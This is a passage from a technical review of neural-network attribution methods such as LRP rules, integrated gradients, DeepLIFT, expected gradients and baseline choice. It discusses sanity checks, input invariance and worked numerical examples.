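Contrastive LRP computes one map for the chosen class and one for all other classes, normalizes both, and subtracts the second from the first. In the example with five layers, the difference between "cat" and "dog" is (0.010, −0.010). Rescaling turns this into a vivid map that does depend on the class, since its signs reverse if the classes are swapped. But the rescaling enlarges a difference of only 1%, which would shrink further with more layers. A related version of Excitation Backprop, a method that uses the z⁺-rule, includes the negative weights of the final layer in the backward pass. Sixt and colleagues expect its maps to become insensitive to the class again in a network with more fully connected layers.

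A map can also highlight the right object without explaining the answer. Arras, Osman and Samek tested the z⁺-rule on a network that answers questions about pictures of simple shapes, and found that its maps highlighted the relevant objects well. They suggested that convergence might matter only in very deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf trained a network of the same kind to 93.47% accuracy and compared 1,000 maps. Changing the question moved the highlighted area, but computing the map for a wrong answer to the same question left it visually unchanged.

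The difference comes from the network's architecture, which attaches the question to every pair of image positions before the final layers. The question therefore changes the activations through which relevance flows. The choice of answer enters only at the final layer, so the map would not show it if someone altered that layer to predict spheres instead of cubes.

### Is the randomization test fair?

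In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues, several of whom were original developers of LRP, object to ranking methods by the randomization test. They ran a patch test on three image classifiers, replacing the 30 highest-scoring regions of an image with blurred copies. Guided Backprop and several LRP variants clearly outperformed the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. The randomization test had ranked these two groups in the opposite order.

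One of their explanations is that SSIM favors noisy maps. Its formula contains the covariance of the two maps, which is near zero if the maps consist of unrelated noise. A generator of random heat maps would therefore get an excellent score, and some of a noisy gradient's good score comes from the same effect. Sarpong and Commey say that passing is necessary for an explanation but not sufficient.

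Binder and colleagues also argue that a randomized network keeps part of its original behaviour. If the unchanged lower layers do not respond to a lake in the background, randomizing the layers above them cannot make the output depend on it. Strong activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least ten times as large as those of another group of the same size. By their theorem, the chance that the weaker group contributes more to a randomly weighted positive sum is at most about 3%. In ResNet-34, skip connections carried so much of the calculation that randomizing one late layer left the class scores strongly correlated with the original ones. A faithful map should therefore also stay similar to the original map.

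They conclude that the test can show whether randomization affects a map, but shouldn't be used to decide which of two passing methods is better. Other researchers they cite found that results also depend on the task, the model and whether the comparison keeps the signs of the scores.

These objections weaken the case against a method with a moderate similarity score. They don't explain the random-logit results, because that test randomizes no weights and noise would lower the SSIM rather than raise it to 1. The patch test is poorly suited to detecting class-insensitive maps because most ImageNet photographs show a single kind of object, so covering whatever the lower layers respond to most will usually hurt the prediction. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (2026) found both effects in the same 200 photographs. Maps that covered the object did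 well on the perturbation tests, yet every LRP rule except the z-rule ranked the pixels almost identically for the network's second class.

### Alignment with the input

Guided Backprop and RectGrad produce maps that resemble those of the z⁺-rule, but rank-1 convergence does not account for these two methods. Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) offer a common explanation in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*. All these rules discard negative terms during the backward pass, which turns the result towards the activations of the layer below.

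In a hidden layer with many random weight vectors that point evenly in all directions, a ReLU outputs zero for the neurons whose vectors point away from the input x, so the active vectors all lie on the same side as x. The gradient adds these vectors with positive and negative coefficients, which largely cancel their common direction. If a rule keeps only the positive coefficients, the components perpendicular to x average out and the sum points approximately along x. The map then looks like the image even though the weights are random. Zheng and colleagues prove this for one random hidden layer and argue that the alignment carries over from layer to layer.

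After training, a network's weights no longer point evenly in all directions, and the alignment is weaker. On a photograph of a bird, the maps from a trained VGG-16 kept the bird's edges but not the leaves and branches behind it. Zheng and colleagues conclude that such maps show which input information the network uses, and that it is a mistake to read them as scores for a decision.

They also tested the rival theories. To challenge rank-1 convergence, they deleted weights instead of randomizing them; for example, they kept only 0.25% of a dense layer's inputs. The maps lost much of their content, although convergence should make them immune to any change in the upper layers. This doesn't cleanly refute the theory, because deleting nearly all weights can produce the zero and perpendicular columns that the theorem excludes, and Sixt and colleagues had already found that upper layers can dim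 whole areas of a map. To challenge Binder and colleagues' explanation, they started the backward pass from either the largest or the smallest 10% of the nonzero activations. From the higher layers, both gave almost the same map, so large activations can't be the main reason for the insensitivity.

The two theories are compatible for the z⁺-rule. Convergence explains why the map has the same direction for every class, and alignment explains why that direction looks like the object.

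### LRP on transformers

Layer normalization and attention break the conservation of relevance in a transformer. Layer normalization rescales features using a mean and variance that depend on the input, and the attention weights also depend on the input. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) explains one solution, which treats these quantities as constants for a given image and passes relevance only through the values that attention mixes. Another, AttnLRP, also propagates relevance through the calculation of the attention weights.

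The dispute about randomization still applies to the new rules. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* found that the αβ-rule's maps kept a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals after full randomization, the highest of all the methods. The paper also describes the backward pass as a probability distribution over paths through the network. Randomization changed this distribution almost as much as possible, even when the maps stayed similar. The information was therefore lost when the method summed the paths into one score per pixel, and someone who sees only the map cannot see it there.

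The study also compared how well maps locate objects with how well they predict the effect of removing pixels. A version of the αβ-rule that concentrates relevance on the strongest paths placed 0.711 of the relevance inside the object's outline, against 0.644 for the best existing methods. But when the researchers removed the highest-scoring pixels, the average class score was 7.48 for this rule and 6.43 for AttnLRP, where lower is better. Settings chosen for this second test lowered the rule's score only to 6.78. The researchers acknowledge that a sharper map can leave out evidence the network uses outside the object.

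### What deep Taylor theory leaves open

Deep Taylor decomposition is the justification for many modified rules. Montavon and colleagues describe the root point as its one free variable. Sixt and Landgraf examined whether the theory restricts the choice of root point enough to make an explanation trustworthy.

A first-order Taylor expansion of a ReLU network is exact if the root point lies in the same linear region as the input, but can be badly wrong otherwise. Take a neuron that outputs max(0, x − 1), which is 2 at the input x = 3. The point x = 0 is a root because the output there is 0, but the gradient there is also 0. An expansion around x = 0 therefore gives an output of 0 at x = 3 and attributes none of the actual output of 2 to the input.

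Sixt and Landgraf prove that expanding one layer at a time doesn't enlarge the set of admissible root points, because at every layer the root point must still lie in the region where the rest of the network is linear. The usual propagation rules don't check this condition. In a test with 1,000 random inputs to a small untrained network, every rule produced some root points outside the region. For the γ-rule, a compromise between the z-rule and the z⁺-rule, only 38.7% of the root points even had the same gradient as the input, and 13.85% gave exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between root point and input could not explain that output.

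If the root points are admissible and stay fixed while the input varies slightly, the whole procedure reduces to

∇f(x) ⊙ (x − x₀)

plus the relevance left at the root point. This is gradient times input with a reference other than zero. The decomposition into layers has then added nothing, and the map inherits the noisy gradient that it was meant to avoid.

If the root points move with the input, a user could enlarge, remove or reverse almost any score by choosing how they move. A hidden neuron's relevance depends on the distance between its value and its root point, and the next step of the decomposition takes the derivative of that relevance. If the root point moves down by 9 whenever the neuron's value rises by 1, the distance grows by 10 instead of 1, and the layer below receives ten times the relevance it would get with a fixed root point. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the theory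 can justify any explanation, including the z⁺-rule's class-insensitive one.

PatternAttribution's root points also change with the input, so any justification for them has to come from the data the method uses to learn its patterns.

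## What does a baseline input do to an attribution?

In deep Taylor decomposition, every neuron has its own root point, and most users never see any of them. With integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, the user instead chooses a single baseline, such as a black image. Both methods divide up the difference between the network's output for the input and its output for the baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) counts an explicit baseline as an advantage, because anyone reading the map can tell what the input was compared with.

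### Averaging the gradient along a path

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients, partly to deal with saturation, the levelling off of a network's output that makes its gradient zero. Their example has a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

The output equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 otherwise. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this unacceptable because they argue that if an input and a baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

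Integrated gradients averages the gradient over all the points on the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. It then multiplies the average by the distance between the feature's two values:

rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second half. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1.

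The scores always sum to f(x) − f(x′). Before integration, the terms for all the features add up to the output's rate of change along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, although a translation system needed up to 1,000.

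The method solves the saturation problem only if the baseline is off the plateau. With a baseline of 1.5, the score in the example would be 0 again, and with a baseline of −1 it would be 2. The scores add up to the model's output for the input minus its output for the baseline, and the latter may not be zero. Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, gave a black image to DETR, an object-detection network, and it still returned bounding boxes and class scores. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking that the model's output for the baseline is close to zero, so that the attributions approximately add up to the output for the input.

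Even with a fixed baseline, the difference in output can be divided among the features in more than one way. Suppose the output is the smaller of x₁ and x₂, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives the whole output of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. An older method from economics switches the features from their baseline values to their actual values one at a time and averages the results over all possible orders. It gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective, but defend the straight line as the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples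 to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness from different sets of axioms. These proofs apply to a given baseline and don't determine which one to use.

### DeepLIFT's finite differences

DeepLIFT gets by with a single backward pass. Shrikumar and colleagues first run the baseline through the network, which gives every hidden neuron a reference value. They write Δ for the difference between a neuron's value on the actual input and its reference value. In place of a derivative, they use a multiplier, which is the part of Δy credited to Δx, divided by Δx. For a weighted sum, the multiplier of each input is simply its weight. For a ReLU with input x and output y, the Rescale rule sets it to

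m = Δy / Δx

This is the slope of the straight line between the reference point and the actual point, whereas the derivative is the slope at the actual point. Multipliers combine across layers by a chain rule, just as derivatives do:

m(x→z) = Σⱼ m(x→yⱼ) · m(yⱼ→z)

A feature's score is its multiplier times its difference from the baseline, and the scores sum to the change in the output.

In the saturation example, as x goes from 0 to 2, the sum 1 − x falls from 1 to −1, the ReLU's output falls from 1 to 0, and f rises from 0 to 1. The three multipliers are −1, 0.5 and −1. Their product is 0.5, which gives x a score of 0.5 × 2 = 1, the same score that integrated gradients gives.

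Finite differences also prevent sudden jumps in the scores. For example, a ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10 outputs 0 at x = 10, and gradient times input gives x a score of 0. Just above 10, the score jumps to slightly more than 10, and the bias gets a score of −10 to compensate. DeepLIFT, with a reference of 0, gives x only the tiny amount that the neuron outputs.

It is less clear how much saturation matters in practice. Shrikumar and colleagues tested several methods on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. They tried to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 20% of an image's pixels, chosen using each method's scores. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient times input, so the researchers inferred that saturation and sudden jumps are uncommon in this kind of data.

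Because every hidden neuron has a reference value, DeepLIFT's scores can depend on how a function is divided into neurons. Sundararajan and colleagues object to this. The following two networks, for example, give the same output for every input:

ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

For the input (3, 1) and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both networks. DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first network and (2, −1) for the second.

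DeepLIFT's second rule for ReLUs, RevealCancel, can bring a cancelled distractor back into the map. It treats the positive and negative contributions to a neuron separately, and credits the positive ones with their average effect before and after the negative ones are added. For example, a neuron that computes ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 0.5) outputs zero for both the input (2.2, 2) and a baseline of zeros, so the Rescale rule gives both features a score of zero. Adding x₁ alone would raise the output by 1.7, but adding it after x₂ has no effect. RevealCancel therefore gives x₁ a score of 0.85 and x₂ a score of −0.85.

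This is useful if both inputs matter, as they do when the output is the smaller of two values, but harmful if the shared amount of 2 is noise. Shrikumar and colleagues noticed this problem with a network that had to detect short patterns of letters in simulated DNA sequences. The scores were less noisy when they used RevealCancel only in the dense layer and the Rescale rule in the convolutional layers. They suspect that the input to an inactive pattern detector is often noise.

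### The baseline as an estimate of the distractor

For a linear model, the gradient is the same everywhere, and both methods reduce to

w ⊙ (x − x′)

A baseline is therefore an estimate of the distractor, as Kindermans and colleagues observed of root points, and x − x′ is the estimated signal. The two-dimensional example, with w = (1, −1), the input (2.5, 2), a signal of (0.5, 0) and a distractor of (2, 2), shows how much depends on this:

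| Baseline x′ | Assumed signal x − x′ | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2.5, 2) | (2.5, −2) |
| (2, 2) | (0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0) |
| (2.25, 2.25) | (0.25, −0.25) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| (−1, −1) | (3.5, 3) | (3.5, −3) |

A baseline removes the distractor only if the baseline contains the distractor. The zero baseline contains none of it, so it gives the same map as gradient times input.

The model's output is zero for all four baselines, so the usual advice to check the baseline's score can't tell them apart. Sundararajan and colleagues note that a zero score is not enough. Tiny changes to a picture of a microscope can give it a score of zero for "elephant", and using that picture as the baseline would leave traces of the microscope in the attribution map. They therefore ask for a baseline that contains no signal at all. All four baselines meet this condition too, because y is zero whenever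 x₁ = x₂. To isolate the signal, a baseline must also contain the same noise as the input.

A fixed baseline can remove only the part of the distractor that is the same in all inputs. If the next input has y = 0.5 and ε = −1, it is (−0.5, −1), and the baseline (2, 2) gives scores of (−2.5, 3). The zero baseline does better, with (−0.5, 1). Removing the whole distractor requires a different baseline for each input. For photographs, that is the kind of reference Montavon and colleagues asked for, the same picture with only the object removed.

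*On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes that a baseline for medical images should score near zero for the class, look like a plausible image, and differ little from the input. Such a baseline is better than a black image but doesn't guarantee a correct attribution. In the example, the closest input with an output of zero is (2.25, 2.25), not the true distractor (2, 2). Using it as the baseline attributes half of the output to x₂, as the filter-based signal estimator does.

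### Features that match the baseline

Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT both give a feature a score of zero if it has the same value in the input and the baseline (xᵢ − x′ᵢ = 0), whatever the network does with the feature. Suppose a model detects dark pixels by computing 1 − x, where 0 is black and 1 is white. A black pixel produces the maximum output of 1, but its score is 0 with a black baseline and 1 with a white baseline.

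The attribution satisfies completeness despite this problem, because the model also outputs 1 for the black baseline, so the scores should sum to 0. The score of 0 is correct in a sense, since replacing a black pixel with a black pixel changes nothing. But a user who wants to know why the model responded to a black beetle or a dark tumour can't learn from it how the black pixels contributed.

Pixels that are similar but not identical to the baseline also tend to get low scores, because their scores are multiplied by their small difference from the baseline. *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients* (Tan, 2022) cites *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) for the finding that integrated gradients tends to ignore such pixels even if they are part of the object. Sarpong and Commey point out that black pixels are features too, and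 that using a zero baseline conflates "important to the model" with "not equal to zero".

The same effect can distort tests of attribution methods. In *A Note about*, a reply to Adebayo and colleagues, Sundararajan and Taly (2018) argue that integrated gradients maps seemed insensitive to randomized weights partly because the comparison included pixels whose scores the baseline had fixed at zero. These pixels score zero in any network, so including them makes any two maps look more alike.

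### Input invariance

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) proposed a test based on the dependence of attributions on a reference. They call a method input invariant if its maps are as sensitive to a transformation of the input as the model is. A transformation that doesn't affect the model should therefore not affect the map.

Their transformation adds the same constant image c to every input. A network can absorb this shift in the biases of its first layer. If a first-layer neuron computes w·x + b, then replacing x with x + c and b with b − w·c gives

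w·(x + c) + (b − w·c) = w·x + b

Every first-layer neuron has the same sum as before, so all later activations and the output are the same too. The gradient also stays the same, because the weights haven't changed and the same ReLUs are active. The two networks give the same output for every pair of corresponding inputs, so any difference between their heat maps must come from the attribution method.

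Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons each on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using pixel values between 0 and 1. They then adjusted its biases to make a second network for pixel values between −1 and 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate.

The gradient, Guided Backprop and PatternNet gave identical maps for the two networks. These methods use the weights or patterns and the states of the ReLUs, but never multiply by the input. Several attribution methods failed the test:

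| Method | Uniform shift | Checkerboard | Drawn cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | changed | changed | changed |
| LRP z-rule (root point of zero) | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | changed | changed | changed |
| Integrated gradients, minimum-value baseline | unchanged | changed | changed |
| PatternAttribution | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

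SmoothGrad passed or failed the uniform shift along with whichever method it was averaging.

In the second and third columns, the constant image is not uniform. When it was a checkerboard, the checkerboard appeared in the heat maps of every method in the table except PatternAttribution. For the cat, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues worked backwards from the map they wanted. They took one digit x̂ and a drawing of a cat ŝ, and computed

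c = ŝ / ∇f(x̂) − x̂

where the division is pixel by pixel. Gradient times input for the shifted digit is then ∇f(x̂) ⊙ (x̂ + c) = ŝ, which is the cat. They limited the shift to 0.3 in either direction, because otherwise the map would have shown nothing but the cat. Although they had designed the shift for gradient times input, the cat was also visible in the maps from the z-rule and from integrated gradients with both baselines.

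In the two-dimensional model, a shift of c = (0, −2) changes the input from (2.5, 2) to (2.5, 0) and the bias to −2. The output is still 0.5, but gradient times input changes from (2.5, −2) to (2.5, 0). The contribution of −2 has moved from the second feature to the bias, which the heat map doesn't show.

The minimum-value baseline is an image filled with the lowest pixel value in the data set, which is black in the original encoding. A uniform shift doesn't change an input's distance from this baseline, because the lowest value shifts by the same amount as all the others. Suppose the data range from 0 to 1 and two pixels have the values 0.4 and 0.9. Lowering everything by 1 gives −0.6 and −0.1, and the minimum becomes −1, so the distances from the baseline are still 0.4 and 0.9. A shift that differs between pixels can change the distances, because the baseline has the same value at every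 pixel. If only the second pixel is lowered by 1 in every image, the values are 0.4 and −0.1 and the minimum is again −1, so the distances become 1.4 and 0.9.

PatternAttribution doesn't multiply by the input either, and it learns its patterns from covariances, which stay the same if a constant is added to the data. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues conclude that it is input invariant by construction. This is true of the linear pattern. But the formula for a₊, which the method uses for ReLU neurons, isn't quite a covariance, and adding c to the data changes its numerator by

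c (E₊[y] − E[y])

This is not zero, because the average output is higher among active inputs. In the two-dimensional example, raising both features by 1 has the same effect as noise that averages 1 and gives x₂ a nonzero score.

The maps in the experiment were nevertheless the same. We would expect this if the researchers centred the data before estimating the patterns, or reused the first network's patterns for the second. Replacing E[y] with E₊[y] in the formula would make the method exactly invariant, but would also remove the difference between active and inactive inputs from the estimated signal.

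### Should the baseline move with the data?

A baseline is an input, so it seems reasonable to shift it along with the other inputs. Tan makes this objection in a reply to the experiment, calling it unfair to compare the minimum-value baseline, which adapts to the data, with a zero baseline that stays fixed. When Tan repeated the uniform shift and moved the zero baseline by the same amount, integrated gradients produced the original map again.

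Shifting the data by c while keeping the baseline at zero is equivalent to keeping the data fixed and shifting the baseline by −c. The second network's output for x + c is the first network's output for x, so the line from 0 to x + c in the second network's encoding corresponds to the line from −c to x in the first's. In the MNIST experiment c was −1 everywhere, so a zero baseline for the second network corresponds to a baseline of 1 for the first, a completely white image. The two maps differ because one is computed with a black baseline and the other with a white one. Similarly, the cat appears because the zero baseline, in the first network's encoding, is a faint negative of the constant image containing the cat.

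If the baseline does move, the two maps must agree. Both ends of the line shift by c, so x − x′ stays the same, and the second network's gradient at each shifted point equals the first network's gradient at the original point. DeepLIFT's scores also stay the same, because every neuron keeps its reference value. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) includes this property as an axiom called affine scale invariance. It requires attributions to stay the same if someone rescales or shifts a feature and adjusts the model, input and baseline to match. For example, a temperature should get the same score in Celsius as in Fahrenheit, even though zero means something different on each scale.

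*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (2011) gave a proof that covers integrated gradients, years before the method had that name. *Explainable Learning with Gaussian Processes* (2024) demonstrates the property on house prices in Taipei. With the average house as the baseline, the attributions were identical for raw and normalized data.

The proof allows a different shift for each feature, so moving the baseline with the input should restore the attribution map even when the shift is not uniform. Tan reports that this failed for a cross-shaped shift, which changed some pixels by 0.5 and left the others alone, and concludes that a network adjusted for a non-uniform shift is effectively a new model. Tan's argument rests on a curve of the network's uncertainty about images filled with a single value. A cross-shaped shift gives such images two values, and the curve doesn't include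 two-valued images, so it can't show that an equivalent path exists. If the map really did change, the most likely reason is a mistake in adjusting the biases or the baseline.

The objection therefore succeeds for integrated gradients and DeepLIFT. The experiment used integrated gradients to answer two different questions, so the answers should have differed. But gradient times input and the z-rule have zero built into their formulas, so the user cannot change the baseline, and their maps do depend on an arbitrary choice of units. One remedy is to multiply the gradient by x − x′ instead of x, as Shrikumar and colleagues did in their DNA experiment, where the reference was the average frequency of each letter.

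The experiment exposes a practical risk even for integrated gradients, because two teams could explain equivalent networks with the same software and default baseline and get different maps. Many implementations use zero as the default, according to Sarpong and Commey, and its meaning depends on how the team prepared the data. Zero is a black image if the pixel values run from 0 to 1, but it is the average image if the program first subtracts that average. Stating the baseline in the original units, or displaying it next to the heat map, would prevent this confusion and would also expose a hidden cat. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues worry more about sound and text, where a manipulated explanation is harder to spot by looking at it.

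Their result is still used as a warning about attribution methods in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, mentions sensitivity to harmless input transformations as one reason to doubt these methods. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) treats the result as the counterpart of its own test, which rewrites a model's parameters without changing its function.

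However, passing the test is only weak evidence for a method. The gradient passes, although it shows the filter rather than the signal. Integrated gradients passes if the baseline shifts with the data. But if the original baseline was zero, the scores still contain the whole distractor, regardless of the units.

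## Which baseline should be used?

Changing the baseline can reverse the order of the features. Suppose a model scores a patient's risk by adding age in years to blood pressure, so that a patient of 70 with a pressure of 140 scores 210. Both weights are 1, so integrated gradients and DeepLIFT give each feature its difference from the baseline:

| Baseline | Age | Blood pressure | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
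| Zeros (0, 0) | 70 | 140 | 210 |
| Average patient (40, 125) | 30 | 15 | 45 |
| Healthy person of the same age (70, 120) | 0 | 20 | 20 |

Blood pressure receives twice as much attribution as age with the first baseline and half as much with the second. All three rows are correct, but each measures attribution relative to a different baseline. A doctor who wants to know what treatment could change needs the third row, which can't be determined from the model alone.

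A baseline of zeros is the hardest to interpret for inputs such as blood pressure, which is never zero in a living person. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the similar example of a model that has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. A level of zero would be fatal, so it is a strange way to represent missing information. Still, constant values are the usual default, and *GANMEX* describes the choice of baseline as "typically treated as an afterthought".

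### Choices for images

The common baselines for a photograph correspond to different questions:

| Baseline | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One colour (black, zero, mean) | Why this picture and not a blank one? | Pixels of that colour score zero |
| Farthest valid image | Why this picture and not its opposite? | The baseline still shows the object's outline |
| Blurred copy | What does the detail add? | Smooth areas get low scores |
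| Random noise | Why this picture and not random pixels? | The scores depend on the draw |
| One real example | Why this picture and not that one? | The scores reflect quirks of the example |
| Many real examples, averaged | How does this picture differ from typical ones? | The average mixes many comparisons |
| Example of another class | Why this class and not that one? | The two pictures also differ in irrelevant ways |
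| Input with an undecided prediction | What made the model decide? | Many different inputs qualify |

The farthest image sets every pixel to black or white, whichever is farther from its original value. No pixel can match the baseline, but the result resembles a high-contrast photographic negative, so it hardly represents missing information. Blurring removes information in a way that people find natural, but a patch of clear sky looks almost the same after blurring, so its pixels get low scores even if the network relies on them.

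Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee compared several of these baselines in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, using the image classifier Inception V4 and 1,000 correctly classified images. They ran the patch test on individual pixels, replacing them with either the mean or a blurred copy. Random noise and samples from the training data did better than most of the other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test also replaced pixels by blurring them. In a second test, they covered a box around the centre of each map's scores. All the baselines did about equally well, and only slightly better than random maps. They suggest this is because the object is usually in the middle of the picture.

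The article does not name a best baseline. Sarpong and Commey cite it when they call the zero baseline "almost always wrong" for images and recommend a blurred or mean image, but the article's experiments don't support a conclusion that strong.

Choosing the baseline with the best-looking map is risky too. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee trained a network on images of handwritten digits after encoding the correct answer in the brightness of each image's top left corner. The network was more than 99% accurate and relied heavily on the corner. A simple edge detector produced a map of the digit that looks like a sensible explanation, but the accurate map highlighted the corner.

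### Averaging over many baselines

Instead of choosing one baseline, a user can draw many from a distribution D, compute integrated gradients for each, and average the results. Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2021) call this expected gradients:

rᵢ = E[ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ ]

The average E is over baselines x′ from D and positions α distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. In practice, a program draws k baselines, picks one random position on the line from each baseline to the input, and averages the k products. This requires k gradients, the same as integrated gradients with k steps, but the sum of the scores converges more slowly to its limit, which is f(x) minus the average output over the baselines.

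D is usually the training data. A feature then scores zero only if its contributions cancel or the model ignores it, not because it has a particular value. We can also naturally interpret the method as assuming that a feature whose value we don't know could have any of its values in the data.

For a linear model, expected gradients gives the same scores as a single baseline at the average of D. For other models, the two can differ. Suppose risk depends on blood sugar x as (x − 5)², and half the people in the data have a level of 3 and half have 7. A patient at 5 matches the average, so the average baseline gives a score of 0. Expected gradients gives −4, because this patient's risk is 4 lower than that of everyone in the data. The expected gradients score is more useful, since nobody in the data has the average level.

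The result depends on the baseline distribution D as much as integrated gradients depends on its baseline. One option is to add Gaussian noise to the input and use the noisy copies as baselines. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* points out that this is nearly the same as SmoothGrad multiplied by the input, except that the gradient is multiplied only by the noise. The noise averages to zero, so for a linear model every score does too. The scores explain how the output at the input differs from the outputs nearby, which is rarely what a user wants to know.

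Averaging can also hide scores with opposite signs. In the risk example, suppose that half the people in the data are 20 years old with a blood pressure of 110, and half are 60 with a blood pressure of 140. A patient with a blood pressure of 125 gets a blood pressure score of +15 compared with the first group and −15 compared with the second. The average is 0, which suggests that blood pressure is irrelevant. Reporting the two groups separately, or reporting the spread of the scores along with their average, would prevent this mistake.

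Another objection comes from *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023), which reports that expected gradients often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background. A photograph's background usually differs from the backgrounds of the training images, so the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ is large there, and any gradient in that area produces a score.

Averaging over baselines does not remove a distractor either. In the two-dimensional example, the data average to (0, 0), so expected gradients gives the input (2.5, 2) the scores (2.5, −2), the same as with a zero baseline.

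### Comparing with another class

A user who asks why a network predicted a tumour usually wants to know why it didn't predict healthy tissue, which suggests using healthy tissue as the baseline. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach with microscope slides. Because the slides are so large, the classifier divides them into patches and works with a list of features that another network has computed for each patch.

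Vu and colleagues reject the usual baselines for such features. A vector of zeros may have an unintended meaning to the classifier, the mean of the data leans towards the most common class, and random patches may come from the same class as the slide. They instead draw patches from 30 slides of the opposite class. They also change what the scores explain. In place of the class score, they attribute the squared distance between the network's outputs at the input and at the baseline, so the scores sum to

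‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²

For a linear model with one output, this only multiplies each integrated gradients score by the total change in output, so the ranking of features by absolute score stays the same. With several outputs or a nonlinear model, the ranking can change.

To test a map, they start with patches from the opposite class and replace them with the slide's own patches, highest scores first. The measure is how often the classifier gives the correct answer along the way. These are some of the results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

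| Slides and classifier | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Contrastive version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes, attention-based | 0.893 | 0.891 | 0.950 |
| Breast cancer in lymph nodes, simpler network | 0.961 | 0.962 | 0.965 |
| Squamous lung cancer, attention-based | 0.396 | 0.396 | 0.603 |
| Lung adenocarcinoma, simpler network | 0.140 | 0.139 | 0.281 |

In the last row, another variant of integrated gradients did slightly better, with 0.302. The contrastive method is clearly ahead in two of the four rows, but the baseline can't explain its lead over integrated gradients, because Vu and colleagues gave every path method the same opposite-class baseline. With that baseline, integrated gradients did no better than the plain gradient, which uses no baseline. The contrastive method's gains must therefore come from attributing the squared distance.

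An opposite-class baseline isolates the signal only if it matches the input in every other respect. In the two-dimensional example, take the input (2.5, 2), with y = 0.5 and ε = 2, and let negative values of y be the other class. A random member of that class might have y = −0.5 and ε = −1, which makes it (−1.5, −1). The scores are then (4, −3), which contain even more of the distractor than before. A member with the same noise, (1.5, 2), gives (1, 0), so x₂ correctly scores zero. *GANMEX* uses a generative network to create a realistic example of the other class that resembles the input, so the quality of the attribution also depends on the generator.

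### Defining the baseline by the prediction

Tan proposed choosing an input for which the classifier is as uncertain as possible, on the grounds that an undecided network has no information about the class. Martino and Tschiatschek (2026), in *FRInGe*, go further and specify only the prediction. With C classes, their reference is the prediction that gives every class a probability of 1/C. The method then finds an input to go with it:

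1. Plot the square roots of the current class probabilities as a point on a sphere, and do the same for the uniform prediction.
2. Mark waypoints along the shortest arc between them. From (0.9, 0.1) to (0.5, 0.5), for example, the halfway point is a prediction of about (0.72, 0.28).
3. Change the input in small steps so that the network's prediction follows the waypoints. Each step takes into account how strongly the prediction responds to each direction of change, and penalties keep the image and the changes smooth.
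4. Add up the gradient of the class score times the change in each pixel along the way.

The scores explain the difference between the original image and the image that the procedure reaches, whose prediction may still not be uniform.

Martino and Tschiatschek compared FRInGe with ten other methods on six image classifiers. On five of them, FRInGe had the best average result in an insertion test that also checks whether the sizes of the attribution scores match the changes in the network's confidence. On ResNet-18 it scored 0.597, against 0.443 for integrated gradients and 0.577 for Blur Integrated Gradients, which follows a path of increasingly blurred images. In the ordinary insertion test, which considers only the order of the pixels, Blur Integrated Gradients scored 0.563 and FRInGe 0.492.

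These results don't isolate the effect of the reference. The versions without the smoothness penalties also moved toward the uniform prediction but did worse, so smoothing accounts for part of the method's success. The researchers also tuned the method's settings on a combination of insertion, deletion and one other score.

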